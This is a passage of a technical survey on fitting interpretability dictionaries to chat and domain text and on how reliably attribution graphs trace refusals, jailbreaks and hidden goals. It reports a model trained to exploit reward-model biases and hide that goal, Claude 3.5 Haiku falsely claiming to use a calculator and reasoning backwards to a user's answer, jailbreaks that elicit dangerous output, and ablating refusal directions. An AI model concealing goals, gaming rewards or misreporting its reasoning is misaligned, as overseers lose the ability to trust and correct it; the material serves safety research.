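| General, cut to an eighth of the features | 80.5% | 48.6% |
| Cut to an eighth, then specialised | 89.6% | 78.8% |

Muhamed and colleagues used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens from the Pile for the specialised SAEs. These SAEs had 908 features active above a small threshold, compared with 602 for the general ones. They report that the additional features explain variance that the general SAEs had left in error nodes, as expected of a better-fitted dictionary. For the smaller SAEs, the researchers deliberately removed features, and finetuning made up for most of the damage.

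The advantage is smaller than it looks for some purposes. After the researchers retrained the classifier without the removed features, worst-group accuracy was about 89% with both kinds of full-size SAE. They also used labelled examples from the balanced set to choose which features to remove, and someone investigating an unknown bias would not have those examples.

### Giving rare examples more weight

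Even in specialised text, training favours whatever is common there. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried replacing the average loss over a batch of $N$ examples with a tilted loss,

$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right).$$

As $t$ approaches zero this becomes the ordinary average, and for very large $t$ it approaches the largest loss in the batch. Differentiating it shows that example $i$ influences training with weight

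$$w_i = \frac{e^{\,tL_i}}{\sum_j e^{\,tL_j}}.$$

Suppose one example in a batch of 1,000 contains a concept that no feature represents and has a loss of 50, while all the others have a loss of 5. That example has 0.1% of the weight in an ordinary average, but 89% with $t = 0.2$. Which features form then depends much less on how often a concept appears and much more on how large the error is.

In a very small SAE trained on children's stories, the tilted loss reduced the error on rare tokens but slightly raised the average error. On physics text, specialised SAEs trained with the tilted loss had features for more of the rare words, and a language model could better predict the features' activations from written explanations. However, many of the features were also broader. A trace needs to detect rare concepts and control each one precisely, but Muhamed and colleagues describe the tilted loss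 as trading some of that control for detecting more rare concepts.

The tilted loss also gives more weight to any example with a large error, whether or not it is of interest. Chat models have a few tokens with extremely large activations, and garbled text tends to have large errors too. Unless these are filtered out, they could dominate training.

### Keeping conversations whole

How researchers feed chat text to the model also matters. Li and colleagues' method runs each conversation through the model separately. They compared it with two baselines that join texts into blocks of 2,048 tokens, one using web text and the other using the same chat data as their method. All the SAEs were trained on about 41 million tokens.

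This design separates the effect of chat text from the effect of keeping conversations whole. For one SAE on the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B, switching from web text to joined chat text cut the squared error on special tokens, such as the chat template's turn markers, by a factor of about 13. Keeping the conversations whole cut it by another 45%. For an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping them whole mattered more and reduced the error about sixfold, even when Li and colleagues limited conversations to 2,048 tokens, the same length as the blocks.

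Most of this doesn't show up in averages over all tokens. Training an SAE for Llama 3.2 3B on joined chat text instead of web text lowered the overall squared error by about 15%, and training on whole conversations lowered it by only another 2%. The share of features that GPT-4o rated as clearly interpretable rose more, from 7% with web text to 10% with joined chat text and 21% with whole conversations.

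Li and colleagues train new SAEs this way, but finetuning could use the same procedure. The procedure should matter for transcoders too, because their inputs also depend on what attention brings in from earlier text. A traced prompt normally stands alone, so training on conversations that also stand alone matches it better.

### Training a second dictionary on the error

Finetuning can damage features that were already useful. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, leave the original SAE unchanged and train a small second one to predict its error. If $\hat{x}$ is the original reconstruction of $x$, the error is $e = x - \hat{x}$, and the second SAE computes

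$$\hat{e} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\text{res}}\;\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}^{\text{res}}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that keeps only a few features active. Training minimises $\lVert e - \hat{e}\rVert^2$ plus a sparsity term on text from the chosen domain. The combined reconstruction is $\hat{x} + \hat{e}$. The second SAE has no constant term in its output, so it contributes nothing unless one of its features is active.

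The researchers added a second SAE to an existing one at layer 24 of each of two base models. Each second SAE had 1,024 features, with about five active on each token, and was trained on a billion tokens. The existing SAEs were one for Qwen2.5 7B that the researchers had trained on educational web pages, and a Llama Scope SAE for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the variance explained before and after adding the second SAE.

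| Text | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 75.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| Educational web pages | 71.9% | 71.7–71.9% | 67.2% | 67.1–67.6% |

On Japanese, the Qwen figure rose from 34.8% to 69.5%. This is more direct evidence about languages than the earlier experiments, because the language model stays the same and only the dictionary improves. Much of the error on Japanese must have been learnable. However, some of the gain may come from a few features for Japanese in general rather than features for the text's meaning.

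At least some of the new features are specific to their domain. One new feature represents hydrogen chemistry, while the most similar feature in the original SAE represents personal relationships.

The same idea should work for a transcoder. The second dictionary $T_2$ would read the MLP's input and learn the original transcoder's error:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx T(x) + T_2(x).$$

In an attribution graph, this would turn part of each error node into features. A trace that stopped at the error node could then continue through these features towards the prompt. Koriagin and colleagues tested this only with SAEs, so how well it works for transcoders is an open question.

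Boosting can split a missing concept across two features when the original dictionary already has a coarse feature that partly represents it. Suppose again that the coarse feature has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the concept's direction $v$. The coarse feature stays active and accounts for its share, leaving an error of length 0.6 at right angles to that feature. The new feature learns the direction of this error, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 to $v$. A missing refusal feature might therefore appear in the graph as a general harm feature plus a second feature for "refusal minus harm". The error would be gone, but neither feature would represent refusal itself, and the reader would have to recognise that the two belong together.

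Boosting is harmful when the second SAE is trained on too little text. With fewer than 100 million tokens, it lowered the variance explained on general text by up to 31%, and this interference became negligible only after about 200 million tokens. That much text is easy to collect in Russian but hard to collect for something like refusals of medical questions.

### Is boosting better than a wider dictionary?

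A more obvious way to add features is to widen the original dictionary, freeze the old features and train only the new ones on text from the domain. Koriagin and colleagues compared the two with the same number of new features and training tokens. They also tested full finetuning, and a method called stitching, which finetunes a copy of the SAE and transfers the 1,024 features that changed most. The results for the Qwen SAE on Russian are typical:

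| Method | Variance explained, Russian | Active features, Russian | Variance explained, general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 45.5% | 57 | 71.9% |
| Boosting | 72.5% | 62 | 71.9% |
| Widening | 74.1% | 71 | 70.8% |
| Stitching | 50.5% | 60 | 70.2% |
| Full finetuning | 82.9% | 50 | 51.7% |

Boosting and widening perform about equally well. This is unsurprising, because if the old features and their activations stay fixed,

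$$\lVert x - (\hat{x} + \hat{e}) \rVert^2 = \lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert^2,$$

so both methods fit the same target. Widening explains slightly more of the Russian text but uses more active features, which would make a graph more crowded. Koriagin and colleagues suspect that new and old features interfere with each other in the widened SAE.

Full finetuning explains far more of the Russian text than any other method and uses the fewest active features. They reject it because it ruins the SAE on general text, but that may be the wrong criterion for tracing. Poor performance on English doesn't matter if all the prompts are in Russian, though it matters a great deal for mixed prompts, such as a Russian request with English instructions from the developer. Including some general text in the finetuning data reduces the forgetting, although boosting still balanced the two kinds of text better in their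 comparison on UN debates.

Widening a dictionary without changing its training text is much less efficient. When Zhuo and colleagues doubled the number of features in their CLTs, unexplained variance fell by about 11%. Adding 1,024 boosted features to the Llama Scope SAE made it about 3% larger and cut unexplained variance on chemistry by a third. The comparison is rough because the first result is for CLTs on general text and the second is for an SAE on a single subject, but the difference is very large.

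### Modelling only what finetuning changed

When the prompts come from a finetuned model, part of a base transcoder's error is the change in the MLPs. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* represents only this change. At each layer, the base model's MLP stays in place, and a small transcoder $T$ runs beside it and learns the difference:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{finetuned}}(x).$$

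The study applied this to the pair of models from the hybrid experiment described earlier, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The adapters have 8,192 features at each of 28 layers. They were trained on 50,000 reasoning transcripts (about 380 million tokens) written by a different reasoning model.

The loss penalises active features and any mismatch with the reasoning model's predictions or its internal states at each layer. A further term compares the final predictions after the internal state is passed from one model to the other halfway through. Without this term, the internal states still matched closely, but predictions became worse when the researchers combined layers from the two models. The term therefore helps ensure that each adapter performs its own layer's computation.

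Adapters with an average of 0.1 active features per token at each layer reduced the hybrid's disagreement with the reasoning model from 28.5% of tokens to 13.6%, and adapters with about 10 reduced it to 9.2%. Retraining the MLPs themselves reached 8.5%, so adapters had little left to learn from this data. Transcoders for whole MLPs typically need 20 to 200 active features per token, so the change in the MLPs is evidently much easier to describe than their full computation.

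A language model sorted 7,000 of the features by the text that activates them. Only 8.6% related to distinctive reasoning behaviour, such as doubting an earlier step. About 48% looked like ordinary language features, and 37% concerned mathematics, science or code. This suggests a base transcoder's errors on a reasoning model may often involve ordinary subject matter. But all the examples came from transcripts about mathematics, code and science, which makes technical labels more likely. The text that activates a feature also shows where the computation changed but not what the change does.

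Some of the features are active almost only on template tokens, and these can affect what the model writes. In one trace, the model had correctly worked out that the answer was 70 and then wrote "Wait". In the graph, "Wait" came from features that promote words of hesitation, which received input from features on the template tokens. The number 70 contributed almost nothing, and the graph contained no features for checking the answer.

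To test this, the study added groups of features to the model with base MLPs, which hardly ever hesitates. With 811 template features alone, it wrote "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens. With 4,812 hesitation features alone, the rate was 1.5, and with both groups it was 8.2. A transcoder trained only on web pages would probably lack features like the template ones, so it would miss part of what makes the model hesitate.

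With an adapter, influence in the graph passes through the base model's MLPs, but no node shows what they compute. Much of the input to the hesitation features appears to come straight from the prompt's tokens, although the base MLPs may do a lot of computation in between. For example, if the base MLPs recognised that a request was about explosives and the adapter turned that recognition into a refusal, the graph would connect the words of the request directly to a refusal feature.

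Low error in such a graph, unlike in an ordinary one, therefore shows only that the adapters capture the change in the MLPs. It doesn't show how well the graph explains the rest. The method also doesn't explain changes in attention.

A researcher could combine an adapter with a base-model transcoder $T_{\text{base}}$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{finetuned}}(x) = T_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) + e.$$

Such a graph would have features for both the original computation and the change. The error would still include everything that $T_{\text{base}}$ gets wrong on unfamiliar text, so this combination would fix the mismatch in weights but not in text.

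### How much data and computing time does it take?

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 GPU. They point out that this training time is spread over all the prompts that people later trace with the CLT. A transcoder for one narrow kind of prompt has fewer uses, so training one from scratch is harder to justify.

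The compute needed to train a CLT rises quickly with the depth of the model, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. To save time, McDougall and colleagues build their CLTs from trained per-layer transcoders, skipping features that repeat a concept already chosen at an earlier layer. This suggests that a researcher could save compute by fitting the per-layer transcoders to the new prompts first and training a CLT only if they help.

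The amount of text needed depends on what the dictionary is for. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens of web text with SAEs trained on 500 million. By 25 million tokens, the SAEs' reconstructions generally preserved the model's predictions almost as well as reconstructions from the 500-million-token SAEs.

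The features themselves took much longer to settle. Ghosh and colleagues paired each feature with one in the 500-million-token SAE and counted a match only if both the encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.7. These are the results for two types of SAE on Gemma 2 2B:

| Training tokens | Matched features, ReLU | Matched features, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
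| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features instead of penalising activation. In one weakly matched pair, the feature in the 5-million-token SAE responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its closest counterpart in the full SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code, so the two would get different labels.

A complete match is unrealistic, since even SAEs trained on the same text with different starting weights differ in many of their features. But the steady rise with more data suggests that a short finetuning run can shrink the error nodes well before the transcoder's new features are stable enough to interpret. Someone who wants to name a new feature in a graph could finetune twice with different random seeds and rely mainly on features that appear both times.

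The results also don't show that 25 million tokens are enough for rare concepts. Reconstruction on ordinary web text depends mostly on common features, and a concept found once in 10 million tokens would appear only two or three times. Kissane and colleagues' SAE handled refusals better when trained on 100 million tokens of user messages. That figure is a more relevant guide because the messages contained many examples of what the researchers were looking for.

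Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations that were as different from each other as possible. This made features easier to explain than random selection did in 79% of comparisons, but it usually made reconstruction worse. It could be useful for labelling features in a small dataset, but random selection is safer for reducing error nodes.

### Choosing a method

The tests use different models, texts and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. The choice of method depends mostly on how much suitable text exists and whether the dictionary still has to work on other prompts.

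| Method | When it fits | Training text in published tests | Main risk | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New dictionary with more of the rare text | The subject is known in advance and a full training run is affordable | Not reported | Features for the style of artificial text | SAEs |
| Full finetuning | All the prompts are of one kind, or the finetuning text also includes general text | 1 billion tokens per domain | Loss of general features | SAEs; transcoders without published before-and-after scores |
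| Finetuning on retrieved text | Only a few examples are available, but a large corpus contains similar text | 8 to 14 million tokens | Fitting the layout of the examples | SAEs |
| Boosting | The old features and labels must stay the same, and there is plenty of text | 1 billion tokens per domain | Concepts split between old and new features; harm from short training | SAEs |
| Widening with the old features frozen | As for boosting, if more active features are acceptable | 1 billion tokens per domain | More crowded graphs | SAEs |
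| Transcoder adapters | The question is what finetuning changed, and the base model is available | 380 million tokens | The base model's computation stays hidden | Transcoders |

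## How far can safety-relevant traces be trusted?

Refusals, hidden goals and jailbreaks are among the worst things to trace with a mismatched dictionary. An assistant's refusals are rare in web text and occur in a chat format that web pages lack. Jailbreaks are often deliberately strange. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that many jailbreaks succeed because they are unlike the examples in a model's safety training. Such prompts are probably also unlike the dictionary's training text, so the dictionary's errors may be largest on the prompts where the model misbehaves.

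Safety auditors also need to establish that a model has no hidden goal, and graphs support this kind of conclusion least. A graph with no feature for a hidden goal is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

### Finding a feature and not finding one

A plausibly labeled feature in a graph is good evidence for a mechanism if suppressing it in the original model changes the output as predicted. If the graph has no feature for a concept, either the model did not use the concept or the dictionary failed to show it.

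A calculation with invented numbers shows how unequal the two kinds of evidence are. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain harmful mechanism. Let $d$ be the chance that a trace shows the mechanism if it exists, and $f$ the chance that a trace appears to show it when it doesn't exist. Finding the mechanism multiplies the odds by $d/f$, and not finding it multiplies them by $(1-d)/(1-f)$. With $f$ at 2%, the researcher's 10% changes as follows:

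| Chance of showing a real mechanism ($d$) | Probability after finding it | Probability after not finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22% | 9.7% |
| 25% | 58% | 7.8% |
| 90% | 83% | 1.1% |

Mismatch lowers $d$ because features are missing, and it can raise $f$ through misleading labels. Requiring a successful intervention mainly lowers $f$. If this requirement cuts $f$ to 0.2% and real mechanisms always pass it, then with $d$ at 25%, a positive finding raises the probability of a real mechanism to 93%, while a negative finding still leaves it at 7.7%. Interventions make positive findings much more convincing but hardly help with negative ones, whose reliability depends on how much the dictionary covers.

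Lindsey and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their traces of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They think that failing to find a problem would justify only a "very modest update" in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), because they could easily have missed one.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, so its published examples are a selection of successes. The estimate is a subjective judgement over many kinds of prompt and shouldn't be read as a 25% chance of detecting a dangerous mechanism. Mismatch can't explain all the failures, since the training data for Haiku's cross-layer transcoder included finetuning text.

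### Which half of a refusal does web text cover?

In one example, a user asks Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. Haiku will advertise either product alone, so to refuse, it must detect that the combination is dangerous. Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of the refusal, "I", because Haiku's refusals usually begin with "I apologize". They then bypassed the refusal by intervening on features in the graph.

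Across graphs for 200 harmful requests from the Sorry-Bench dataset, several dozen features were consistently influential. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, are mostly active in ordinary documents. These features feed into features for harmful requests in general, which are mostly active in conversations between a user and an assistant.

Lindsey and colleagues also report that dictionaries trained only on pretraining data "had very few refusal features". They take this as a hint that a model learns about separate harms during pretraining, and that finetuning then connects them to a general concept of a harmful request. This is plausible, but by the frequency argument, such a dictionary would have few refusal features even if the model had many. A better test would use a dictionary trained on conversations to look for general harmful-request features in the base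 model.

A dictionary trained on web text should cover specific dangers better than the general concept of a harmful request. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, fits this expectation. It used Gemma Scope SAEs, which for this model size come from the base version.

The study measures refusal by how far the activation on the last prompt token points along the refusal direction at layer 15. It then calculates the gradient $g_t$, which gives the effect on this measure of a small change to the layer 5 activation at token $t$. The score for an SAE feature with decoder vector $d_i$ is

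$$s_i = \sum_t g_t^{\top} d_i.$$

A high score means that adding the feature at layer 5 should push the model towards refusing.

Gemma normally answers the three test prompts, which are harmless requests about hugging someone, testing a new bacterium in a laboratory and getting a client to pay. The top features included some for sexual content, infectious disease and scams. Adding one of these features to the prompt tokens, usually at its maximum normal activation, made Gemma refuse for a related reason. For instance, the scam feature made Gemma refuse to explain how to scam people. On the hugging prompt, randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal measure.

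Galichin and colleagues' case study shows that base-model SAEs contain features that can trigger refusals in a chat model. But the study's score ignores whether a feature is active on the prompt, so the results show what could make Gemma refuse these requests but don't explain a refusal that happened. Galichin and colleagues suspect that the method would work less well on prompts the model already refuses, because the refusal signal may be saturated there. They also wrote the three prompts by hand and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

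### Claims about what a model did not do

Lindsey and colleagues traced Haiku when it had to work out the cosine of 23423, which it can't do directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. They think Haiku was guessing, but they acknowledge that it may have done some computation that the graph didn't capture.

In the other trace, the user said they had already worked out the answer by hand. The graph showed Haiku working backwards from that answer to an intermediate value that would lead to it. Suppressing the features involved made that value less likely. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning changed to reach the new one. The claim that Haiku worked backwards is much more secure than the claim that it guessed, because it rests on features that were present and on a behavioural test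 that doesn't use the dictionary.

Activating a missing feature can strengthen a claim that something is absent from a model's computation. One disguised request got Haiku to start giving dangerous instructions before it refused. The graphs for the start of the reply showed no strong path towards refusal. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that Haiku had recognised the weapon but had not yet connected it with the request to make one. When they activated a feature for making the weapon at ten times the strength it had later in the reply, features for harmful requests became active and Haiku could refuse immediately. Activating features for the weapon in general did not make refusal the most likely outcome at any strength they tried.

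This is fairly good evidence that the later steps of the refusal were intact but lacked the right input. The CLT also had features for the relevant concepts, since those features were active when a user made the same request openly. Without this comparison, a researcher could not tell whether the concept was missing from the model's computation or from the CLT's dictionary.

The same example shows a gap that better training text would not fix. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a group of features that seemed to help start the delayed refusal. Haiku still refused, in different words, when the attention patterns were frozen, but it went on complying when they were free to change. An important part of the mechanism therefore ran through attention, which the graph treats as fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced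 a way to explain attention patterns in terms of features and include those explanations in graphs.

### A hidden goal found without chat data

Lindsey and colleagues' most encouraging result for mismatched dictionaries comes from a model with a hidden goal. Other researchers had trained the model on documents about a fictional study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The documents described biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training rewarded the model for exploiting some of these biases, and it began to exploit others too. Training also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not reveal its goal when asked.

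Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, using only pretraining data, which included the fictional documents but no text formatted as a conversation. In ordinary documents, one feature was active almost exclusively on text about the fictional study or its biases. But it was also active on every one of 100 short prompts in chat format. Without the format, it was active on only one of them, a request for a poem, which relates to one of the biases.

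Suppressing this feature and several related ones greatly reduced the biased behaviour:

| Biased behaviour | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Following a poem with a verse about the poem itself | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising a call to the emergency services after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Encouraging the user to vote after the same question | 56% | 0% |
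| Naming the best ingredient for soup | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

A dictionary can therefore reveal a safety-relevant mechanism in conversations even if its training data contains no conversations. The frequency argument helps explain why this worked even though refusal features were scarce in other dictionaries trained only on pretraining data. The fictional documents gave the CLT many examples of the concept, and finetuning then activated the concept in a new situation. This resembles the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues describe.

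If a model develops a goal only through reinforcement learning, there may be no such documents, and a similar CLT could miss the goal. Lindsey and colleagues list subtler goals of this kind as an open question. They also knew the hidden goal before they started, whereas an auditor would not.

The CLT was not trained on the chat format, so one of its features might activate on every conversation by mistake, producing a false positive. The drop in biased behaviour makes this unlikely to be the whole explanation. Running the same CLT on a version of the model without the hidden goal would test this further.

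The soup example also shows that a real mechanism may not be the main cause of an answer. Features for the reward-model biases contributed to "Chocolate", but features active in all kinds of recipes contributed more. Training had directly rewarded the model for adding chocolate, and the model seems to have learned this partly as a simple habit.

### Why did the Llama 2 interventions fail?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) compares graphs for pairs of harmless and jailbreak prompts in Llama-2-7B-chat, an older Meta model. Four of the 30 jailbreaks worked. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for each layer, and their main graphs cover the first six of the model's 32 layers. Whether a jailbreak worked had a correlation of 0.46 with how much the strongest paths changed between the paired prompts.

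Wagle and colleagues do not name the text they trained the transcoders on, so readers can't judge how much it differed from the jailbreaks. The graphs also have several other problems that could explain the results even if there were no mismatch.

The model works very badly without error nodes, which is a warning sign. On ten samples, the average divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.0014 with error nodes and 46.96 without them. Wagle and colleagues present this as showing that a faithful graph needs error nodes. But error nodes guarantee a match, so the 0.0014 is not evidence about the transcoders. If 46.96 is an average per token in natural logarithms, the transcoders on their own did much worse than giving equal probability to all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, which would score at most $\ln 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$. Errors build up across layers in such a test,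 so the result doesn't measure what share of a graph's influence comes from error nodes.

The scores for individual layers show where some of the trouble lies. Wagle and colleagues write that every layer's transcoder explains over 98% of the variance, but their own results contradict this. They also trained transcoders of the same size, with the same training budget, on Pythia-6.9B:

| Layer | Llama 2: variance explained | Llama 2: active features | Pythia: variance explained | Pythia: active features |
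|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 2.7 | 99.9% | 137 |
| 5 | 44% | 3.5 | 99.9% | 154 |
| 10 | 69% | 16 | 98% | 136 |
| 15 | 89% | 38 | 99% | 174 |

These scores come from held-out data, presumably similar to the training text, so the large errors at layers 3 and 5 are probably not due to mismatch. Small dictionaries are probably not the main cause either, since Pythia's did well with the same number of features. Wagle and colleagues attribute the errors to the sparsity setting, which fits the fact that very few features are active in Llama 2.

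Transcoder size probably still matters for rare concepts. If the pattern in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs held for these much smaller transcoders, a concept would need to occur about once in 4,000 tokens to have a 50% chance of getting a feature. Few specific kinds of harm are that common even in chat data, so better training text alone would not give these transcoders features for most kinds of harm.

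The missing layers are a separate limitation. The refusal directions in the studies described earlier come from the middle of the model, well after layer 5 of 32. When Wagle and colleagues extended the graphs to layer 15, the correlation with successful jailbreaks fell from 0.46 to 0.21 and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to poor reconstruction in the added layers and maintain that the original result stands, but two of the worst-reconstructed layers, 3 and 5, were already in the original graphs. The measurements for individual prompt pairs were also almost uncorrelated between the two analyses (−0.06). With only four successful jailbreaks, the original result could easily be chance.

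The graphs also connect features only at the same token position, so they omit the information that attention moves between tokens. A model needs this information to understand a request as a whole.

For each successful jailbreak, Wagle and colleagues zeroed the three features whose activation had increased most compared with the harmless prompt. None of the four interventions restored the refusal, although Wagle and colleagues write in their abstract that targeted interventions improve robustness. They conclude that jailbreaks spread their effects over many redundant features.

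That may be true, but the three features made up only about 15% of the newly added activation, and the researchers chose them by activation rather than by their effect on the output. The features that mattered could also be in later layers or hidden in error nodes. The failed interventions don't show which explanation is correct.

To separate the causes, researchers would need transcoders for all layers with properly tuned sparsity. They could then measure the effect of mismatch by changing only the training text from web pages to conversations, and the effect of size by changing only the number of features.

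### Tracing one model's replies with another

The gap between model and dictionary is even wider in *Risk and Refusal*, the study of responses to suicidal thoughts, which traced Qwen2.5-1.5B's replies using Qwen3-1.7B and its transcoders. Each graph explains one token that Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote. To check the substitution, the study counted how often Qwen3-1.7B also gave that token the highest probability.

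| Model that wrote the reply | Model traced | Explained token was the top prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Same | 36 of 41 graphs |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Same | 44 of 54 graphs |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B | 38 of 70 graphs |

In nearly half of the Qwen graphs, Qwen3 would have favoured a different token from the one being explained. Even where the two models agree on the token, they may have reached it in different ways.

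In these graphs, concepts related to suicide risk had only a weak link to supportive language. The study provisionally suggests that the model may recognise risk but make little use of that recognition when writing the reply. This negative finding calls for particular caution because the link could run through error nodes, and the study reports neither the share of error in the graphs nor the transcoders' training text.

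The study's causal evidence comes from different models and doesn't use transcoders. The researchers calculated a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm. They then removed it from Phi-4-mini's activations on samples chosen to include many refusals. The explicit refusal rate fell from 20–31%, depending on the dataset, to under 1%. Removing a random direction had little effect.

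This supports the claim that Phi-4-mini refuses people in distress partly through the same mechanism it uses to refuse harmful requests. But when refusal was suppressed in Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies with at least one safety problem rose in five of six comparisons.

When a researcher already has a specific hypothesis, a direction calculated from suitable prompts can be better than a mismatched transcoder because it doesn't rely on a dictionary that could be missing features. Transcoders are more useful for discovering mechanisms nobody has thought to test, but missing features are also hardest to notice in that kind of search.

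### What a safety trace should report

Researchers who publish a safety-relevant trace should report what text the transcoder was trained on, how much of it there was, whether it included the chat template, and which version of the model supplied the activations. If a company can't publish the text, it could publish how often each concept on a list of safety-relevant concepts appears in it. Readers could then estimate whether the transcoder was likely to have features for those concepts.

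The trace should also give the share of error on the tokens that matter most. In the notation of the replacement score, the error share for a group of tokens $S$ is

$$E_S = \sum_{u \,\in\, \text{errors at } S} B_{t,u}.$$

The error share summed over all tokens equals one minus the replacement score. Two refusals could both have a replacement score of 0.6 and so a total error share of 0.4. If 0.35 of that comes from the words describing the dangerous part of the request in one refusal, its graph can't explain why the model refused, but if the same amount comes from a polite opening phrase in the other, the explanation may still be useful.

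For a refusal, the tokens to check include the harmful words and the formatting between the request and the reply. Lindsey and colleagues often found harmful-request features active on the line breaks there. Their published graphs combine the errors from all layers into one node per token, which makes large errors easy to locate. The circuit-tracer library from Hanna and colleagues already calculates the direct effects of every error node, so reporting $E_S$ takes little extra work. Researchers should calculate $E_S$ before pruning the graph and compare it with its value for a harmless prompt in the same format.

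The third requirement is to intervene on the original model and let attention change freely. Lindsey and colleagues consider effects on the model's output the most important validation, because some effects on other features are guaranteed to match the graph. A control should change random features by a similar amount, and the report should include interventions that failed.

Claims that a model did not use a concept need further support. Researchers should show that the dictionary has a feature for the concept and that this feature activates on a similar prompt where the model clearly uses the concept. Activating the feature on the original prompt should then change the output, as it did for Haiku's delayed refusal. Reporting the number of prompts tried also helps, since a clear graph is weaker evidence if the researchers discarded many unclear ones to find it.
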